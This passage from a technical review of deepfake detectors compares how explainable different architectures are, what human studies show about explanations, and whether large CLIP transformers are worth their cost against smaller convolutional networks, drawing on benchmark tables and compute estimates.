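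This design needn't reduce accuracy. In the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, the patch detector built on ResNet-18 had a slightly higher AUC on familiar fakes than the full Xception and ran about seven times as fast. Both were close to chance on the hard mixed set. Patch scores don't explain why a patch looks fake, and a patch classifier can miss a forgery visible only as a mismatch between distant parts of the face.

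FFD, the version of Xception that learns to mark the altered region, uses its mask to strengthen or weaken the features that reach later layers. The mask influences the decision, but it doesn't show which details inside the marked region mattered. In the same benchmark, FFD took only 13% longer than plain Xception, and its accuracy was sometimes much better and sometimes much worse.

A prototype network compares a face with stored examples and bases its decision on the similarities. It can show a reviewer the training images that the face most resembles. *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection* describes one such detector, which Aghasanli and colleagues built on a transformer to detect images from diffusion models. They judged its explanations on only a few examples.

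ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features at each of 49 positions, so comparing an image with 100 prototypes takes about 10 million multiply-adds, or 0.25% of the network's total. But similarity can also mislead, because a face may resemble a stored fake in its lighting or hairstyle rather than in any trace of forgery.

Another approach explains a decision in terms of concepts instead of places in the image. *Why Fake?* (2026) represents the features inside a detector as a neutral part plus an amount of each learned concept. To test whether the concepts drive the decision, the researchers combine the neutral part from one image with the concept amounts from another. If they do, the detector should classify the combination like the second image. This tests cause and effect without putting patches on the face. Success would show that the concepts together drive the decision, but not that each one is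 named correctly.

### Do explanations help people judge videos?

Most studies of deepfake explanations measure which ones people prefer, not whether the explanations help them make better decisions. In *Quantitative Metrics for Evaluating Explanations of Video DeepFake Detectors* (2022), 34 people rated four ways of displaying heatmaps on ten videos each. They preferred structured displays, such as highlighted parts of the face, to noisy maps. When the detector performed badly and its map was uninformative, a better display didn't help.

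People's preferences can also conflict with accuracy. In *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations* (2021), 84 people saw two heatmaps for each fake, one from an ordinary detector and one from a version that ignored fine detail invisible to people. They chose the map closer to their own idea of why the image was fake, and 71% of the votes went to the second detector's maps. Yet the experiments with early downsampling showed that invisible detail can be some of the best evidence of a generated image, so a detector that ignores it may be easier to understand but less accurate.

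Written explanations have had similar tests. In a survey for *LayLens* (2025), 15 people each examined ten manipulated images and preferred simplified text to a more complex version in 65% of cases. Most said the tool made them more confident about spotting deepfakes. The survey included no real images, so it couldn't show whether the explanations also made people suspicious of those. The preference for simple explanations was weaker in *XPlainVerse* (2026), where 46.5% of answers favoured them and 38.3% favoured complex ones.

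In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) measured understanding more directly by asking people to predict an ordinary CNN image classifier's output on new images. Heatmaps helped people learn which features the network responded to, which supports using heatmaps to look for shortcuts, but gave very little help with the predictions.

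*Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* cites earlier studies in which AI predictions or explanations helped people detect deepfakes more accurately. But a person who simply copies a good detector's verdict will also become more accurate. To isolate the effect of the heatmap, a study would have to compare people who see only the detector's score with people who see both the score and the heatmap. It should also include videos that the detector gets wrong, because a convincing heatmap could make people trust a mistake.

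### Do some architectures give better explanations?

Studies that compare explanations across architectures cover only some of the five families and mostly use other kinds of pictures. In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) trained VGG16, ResNet-50 and the newer ConvNeXt-Tiny on photographs of everyday objects. They compared 90 saved versions of these networks, with accuracies from about 10% to 80%.

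The faithfulness of Grad-CAM's explanations did not consistently rise or fall with accuracy for any of the three. Biswas kept the network fixed and changed the fakes, so the two results don't conflict. With CRAFT, which explains decisions through concepts, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny gave more faithful explanations than VGG16.

The ranking also depended on what Göller and colleagues measured. One measure was stability, or how little an explanation changed after a tiny change to the image. Grad-CAM's maps were most stable for ConvNeXt-Tiny and least stable for VGG16, while CRAFT's explanations were most stable for VGG16. VGG16 also had the most concentrated Grad-CAM maps, which are easy to read but not necessarily right.

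*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compared CNNs with a small transformer on factory inspection images. Removing the pixels ranked highest by the transformer's attention map lowered its confidence much faster than removing those ranked highest by Grad-CAM lowered the CNNs' confidence. Both the network and the explanation method changed, so the result can't show which one made the difference.

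Shahid and Mehboob describe work on deepfakes by Mansoor and Iliev, who looked for recognisable facial concepts inside ResNet-50, VGG-16 and Inception-v3. Mansoor and Iliev found such concepts across the networks, but this doesn't show which network's decisions are easiest to explain.

Ranking the five families fairly would require training each one several times on the same faces, with the same crop size. It would also require comparing every map with a random one, separately for familiar and unfamiliar fakes. Until someone does this, explainability is a weak reason to choose one of these backbones over another.

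## When is a larger transformer worth its cost?

A large pretrained transformer can be worth using on a server that has to recognise unfamiliar face swaps and reenactment. In one comparison, a detector built on the transformer from CLIP had an AUC of 0.90 on unfamiliar face swaps, while Xception had 0.71. But the CLIP detector did worse than Xception on wholly generated faces. The version of CLIP in most such detectors needs about 20 times as many multiply-adds as ResNet-50. Much of CLIP's advantage comes from pretraining, which a convolutional network can also have.

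### How a vision transformer works

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. In each layer, an operation called attention scores how relevant every patch is to every other, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to mix information between the tokens.

Suppose a patch on the left eye attends to only two others, the right eye with a score of 2 and the cheek with a score of 0. The weights are e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88 and 0.12. If the two patches hold the values 5 and 1, the left-eye patch receives 0.88 × 5 + 0.12 × 1 = 4.5, mostly from the right eye.

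A convolution combines only neighbouring positions and applies the same weights to every image. Attention can relate one eye to the other in the first layer, and its weights depend on the image. But transformers tend to need more training data, because they have to learn that neighbouring patches are usually related, an assumption built into convolutions.

### Why features from large image collections may carry over

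A detector trained on a few forgery methods can succeed by learning only the traces those methods leave, and may then classify any face without those traces as real. Pretraining on a large, varied collection of images gives the network general features before it is trained on labelled fakes. CLIP learned its features by matching pictures with captions. DINO learned without captions, by producing similar features for different crops of the same picture.

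According to *PairCLIP-SWA* (2026), Ojha and colleagues found that a simple classifier on CLIP's unchanged features worked far better across generators than retrained convolutional networks did. It is one of several papers that build on this early result.

An earlier layer sometimes gives more useful features than the last one. *Leveraging Failed Samples* (2025) compared four of CLIP's 24 layers and got the highest accuracy from the 12th, perhaps because it still holds both fine texture and information about the picture's content. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on each layer of DINOv3 using Celeb-DF, then tested each classifier on Celeb-DF++. The AUC was 0.797 at the sixth layer but 0.483 at the eleventh. The 0.797 is probably somewhat optimistic because it is the highest of all the layers' results on the test data.

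A pretrained network's unchanged features are rarely enough to detect face forgeries. In *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on FaceForensics++ and tested them on 14 other datasets. A linear classifier on CLIP's unchanged features had an average AUC of 0.760. Adjusting only the normalisation layers, which rescale the tokens and hold about 0.03% of the network's parameters, raised the average to 0.903. Retraining the whole network led to rapid overfitting.

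### What the larger network costs

Most of these detectors use a version of CLIP called ViT-L/14. It divides a 224-pixel image into 16 × 16 = 256 patches and adds one token that summarises the image. It has 24 layers, and each token holds 1,024 numbers. The weights in each layer amount to about 12 × 1,024², a third of them for attention and the rest for a small network that processes each token separately. Leaving aside a few small parts, the totals are:

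```
parameters       24 × 12 × 1,024²                               =  302 million
multiply-adds    24 × (12 × 257 × 1,024²  +  2 × 257² × 1,024)  =  80.9 billion
```

The term with 257² covers the exchange between patches, which is only 4% of the arithmetic at this image size.

The parameter count matches the 304 million that Yermakov and colleagues report, but not the 124 million that Tao and colleagues report. Tao and colleagues also list 162 billion FLOPs for ViT-L/14 and 4.8 billion for ResNet-50, a ratio of 34. The ViT-L/14 figure is consistent with counting multiplications and additions separately, while the ResNet-50 figure is close to that network's 4.1 billion multiply-adds, which count each pair as one operation. Counting both networks the same way gives a ratio of about 20. Tao and colleagues' storage figure of 88.3 megabytes is also far too low, since 304 million parameters take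 1.2 gigabytes at 32 bits.

*Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reports times for three smaller networks on an H200 graphics card, processing one image at a time. Its FLOP counts appear to be doubled, so the table shows half the reported values. The A100 times for ResNet-50 come from Keras, and those for ViT-L/14 come from Yermakov and colleagues.

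| Network | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-adds (billions) | Time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 25.6 | 4.1 | 4.6 (A100) |
| ResNet-50, CLIP's version | 38.3 | 6.1 | 22.0 (H200) |
| ViT-B/32 | 87.9 | 4.4 | 16.0 (H200) |
| ConvNeXt-base | 88.1 | 15.4 | 44.3 (H200) |
| ViT-L/14 | 304 | 81 | 8.3 (A100) |

A transformer can be fast. ViT-B/32 uses patches 32 pixels wide, so it processes only 50 tokens and needs about as much arithmetic as a standard ResNet-50. It was faster than CLIP's ResNet-50 in the same test. Times from different studies are not comparable. The small networks took longer on the H200 than ViT-L/14 took on the older A100, probably because software overhead accounted for most of their running time.

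On a server, even ViT-L/14 may be affordable. It would take about 35 hours of A100 time to check 15 frames from each of a million clips, compared with 19 for ResNet-50. If the clips all arrived within a day, the platform would need two A100s for classification instead of one, in addition to the hardware for decoding and face detection.

The difference matters much more on a phone. A processor that performs 100 billion multiply-adds per second would need about 0.04 seconds to run ResNet-50 and 0.8 seconds to run ViT-L/14. Yermakov and colleagues' unoptimised program also used about two gigabytes of graphics memory.

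### Accuracy on unfamiliar fakes

The benefit depends on the type of fake. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DeepfakeGenome*, trained detectors on FaceForensics++ and tested them on 59 newer forgery methods. They used the same number of passes over the data for every detector, but a lower learning rate for CLIP. Two of the detectors use CLIP. One is plain CLIP with all its weights retrained, and the other is Effort, which freezes the main components of CLIP's weights and trains the remainder. LSDA uses EfficientNet-B4 and mixes the features of different forgery types during training. The AUCs were:

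| Type of fake | Methods | Xception | Plain CLIP | Effort | LSDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reenactment | 3 | 0.768 | 0.862 | 0.934 | 0.803 |
| Face swaps | 6 | 0.706 | 0.861 | 0.902 | 0.686 |
| Edited faces | 11 | 0.649 | 0.737 | 0.842 | 0.655 |
| Wholly generated faces | 39 | 0.632 | 0.598 | 0.574 | 0.751 |
| All | 59 | 0.649 | 0.664 | 0.675 | 0.729 |

Effort was clearly best on altered faces and worst on wholly generated ones. On images from closed commercial generators, its AUC was 0.441, compared with 0.815 for LSDA. LSDA had the best overall average mainly because two thirds of the deepfake methods in the test set generate whole faces. A test set with more face swaps would have favoured Effort.

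Wang and colleagues suggest that such a large network overfits to FaceForensics++ because the dataset is too simple. They also suspect that CLIP-based detectors learn to flag faces that look less natural than real ones, so these detectors would fail on realistic generated faces. They didn't test either explanation by training on more varied fakes.

The table leaves out plain EfficientNet-B4 because its results are inconsistent. Wang and colleagues list an AUC of 0.740 on wholly generated faces, but that figure would have to be about 0.55 to produce the model's overall average of 0.612.

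The training method strongly affects CLIP's results on Celeb-DF++. Pagon and colleagues list AUCs of 0.723 for Xception, 0.691 for plain CLIP and 0.830 for Effort, all trained on Celeb-DF. Plain CLIP scored lower than Xception, but Effort, which trains CLIP differently, raised its AUC by about 0.14.

CLIP also recognised unfamiliar fakes better than Xception and EfficientNet-B4 in Biswas's DF40 tests, though its scores were no better calibrated than theirs at the same AUC. In *Detecting Deepfakes with Multivariate Soft Blending and CLIP-based Image-Text Alignment* (2026), a CLIP detector averaged 0.812 on five unfamiliar datasets, against 0.766 for Xception. The CLIP detector's training also included specially blended fakes, so the backbone may not explain the whole gain.

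### Fakes from the internet and new video generators

The first results for CLIP on fakes collected from social media were poor. Chandra and colleagues tested two detectors on the images in Deepfake-Eval-2024. A detector with one trained layer on top of CLIP had an AUC of 0.56. NPR, a convolutional detector that uses differences between neighbouring pixels, had an AUC of 0.53. After retraining on 60% of the images, NPR reached 0.73, but the CLIP detector stayed at 0.56 and labelled every image fake. The best commercial detector scored 0.90.

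Castaneda and colleagues showed that this failure came from the training, not from CLIP. They used the same data split but retrained all the weights and tried several learning rates. Test accuracy was 81% for ViT-B/32 and ConvNeXt-base and 79% for ResNet-50, compared with 63% for Chandra and colleagues' CLIP detector. Always answering "fake" would have given 61%. The test set had 789 images, so the two-point gap between the networks is about 16 images and could easily be due to chance. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports a higher AUC, 0.915, for its own system on the dataset's images.

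Large pretrained networks still fail on many fully generated videos. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent video generators to make 2,420 clips of people speaking. They tested nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++, most of them built on CLIP, DINO or similar networks. Their AUCs ranged from 0.44 to 0.70 on these clips, compared with 0.76 to 0.94 on Celeb-DF++. Human viewers recognised 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real videos. The detectors had learned from altered faces, so training on generated video might help. The study included none of the standard convolutional backbones, so it doesn't show whether they would do better.

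### Architecture or pretraining?

Castaneda and colleagues come closest to separating the two effects. They trained each of their three networks from random weights, from ImageNet weights and from CLIP weights. The table gives the best accuracy on the validation images over six combinations of learning rate and schedule (in %):

| Network | No pretraining | ImageNet | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.5 | 81.2 | 81.2 |
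| ViT-B/32 | 69.2 | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| ConvNeXt-base | 65.8 | 80.3 | 84.6 |

Pretraining added 13 to 19 points for the two larger networks, more than any difference between pretrained architectures. ConvNeXt-base is convolutional and had the highest score with CLIP weights, so CLIP's benefit isn't limited to transformers. ResNet-50's 79.5% without pretraining looks like an outlier, since its other five settings gave 64 to 71%.

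The validation set had only 116 images, so one image changes the accuracy by almost one percentage point, and choosing the best of six settings inflates every score. The learning rate and schedule mattered at least as much as the choice of network. With CLIP weights, ViT-B/32 scored from 60.7% to 83.8% depending on these settings.

Wang and colleagues also compared transformers with and without CLIP's pretraining, but on attribution, which means identifying the generator that made a fake. Their score averages three measures of how well a network's features group fakes by generator, tested on generators and footage absent from training. The transformer without CLIP's pretraining scored 0.293, below Xception's 0.333. CLIP scored 0.462 with its weights unchanged and 0.707 after retraining. DINOv2, also a large pretrained transformer, scored only 0.487, so the kind of pretraining matters too.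 Attribution is a different task from telling real from fake, but these results don't suggest that the transformer design helps by itself.

### Where small convolutional networks keep up

On some older benchmarks, a well-trained convolutional detector does almost as well as CLIP. Yermakov and colleagues list an AUC of 0.954 on Celeb-DF for LAA-Net, which builds on EfficientNet-B4, and 0.960 for their own CLIP detector. On DFDC, the scores are 0.869 and 0.871. EfficientNet-B4 has about a sixteenth of ViT-L/14's parameters. These AUCs come from the detectors' original papers, so the training conditions differ. When Yermakov and colleagues re-ran the Effort detector, its score on Celeb-DF was 2.4 points lower than published, more than the gap between LAA-Net and their own detector.

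Small networks can also match CLIP on generated images. In Tao and colleagues' tests on mostly GAN-generated images, their 2-bit ResNet was on average 2.7 points more accurate than Ojha and colleagues' CLIP detector. On the only set of face swaps, the CLIP detector was 3.3 points more accurate than the ResNet, but FreqNet, a convolutional network, was 8.7 points more accurate than the CLIP detector.

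A study from January 2026 seems to favour the transformer but is weak evidence. Sheikh, Kirtonia and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Deepfake Detection Using CNN and Vision Transformer Architectures*, used 140,000 real and StyleGAN-generated faces:

| Network | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 99.1 |
| MobileNetV3 | 98.0 |
| Small CNN with three convolution layers | 95.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.3 |

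All the fakes came from one generator, and Sheikh and colleagues ran no test on another dataset, so the results don't show which network would recognise unfamiliar fakes. They describe stronger augmentation for the transformer than for the other networks. ResNet-50's result covers about 10,900 images, compared with 20,000 for the others. A three-layer network also beat ResNet-50 by 11 points, which would be unlikely if ResNet-50 had been properly trained, so its training or testing probably went wrong. On what appears to be the same dataset, the small convolutional network that Karathanasis and colleagues compressed was almost exactly as accurate as Sheikh and colleagues' transformer.

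### Combining and distilling

Combining two networks helps when they respond to different evidence. In their attribution test, Wang and colleagues retrained a copy of CLIP on pictures cut into small patches and shuffled, which forces the network to rely on fine detail. They combined its features with those of Effort, which preserves more of what CLIP learned about image content. The pair scored 0.806, against 0.747 for Effort alone and 0.707 for ordinary CLIP. Pairing Effort with DINOv2 scored 0.677, worse than Effort alone. Either pair needs about twice the computation because it runs two large transformers.

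A network can also combine convolutions and attention. Chandra and colleagues retrained one such hybrid, GenConViT, on internet videos and got an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.71 for a retrained convolutional network that analyses changes over time. The best commercial video detector scored 0.79. The two retrained detectors differ in more than their use of attention, so the gain may have other causes.

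A cheaper arrangement is two-stage screening, with a small convolutional network first and a transformer second.

Distillation could in principle pass some of CLIP's ability to a network small enough for a phone, but there is no evidence yet that it does. The successful distillations in the section on compression all used convolutional teachers, and the one attempt with a transformer failed. A convincing test would be to train the same MobileNet with and without a CLIP teacher and compare the two on unfamiliar generators. Familiar fakes are not enough for this test because a student can match its teacher on them without learning the features that carry over to new generators.
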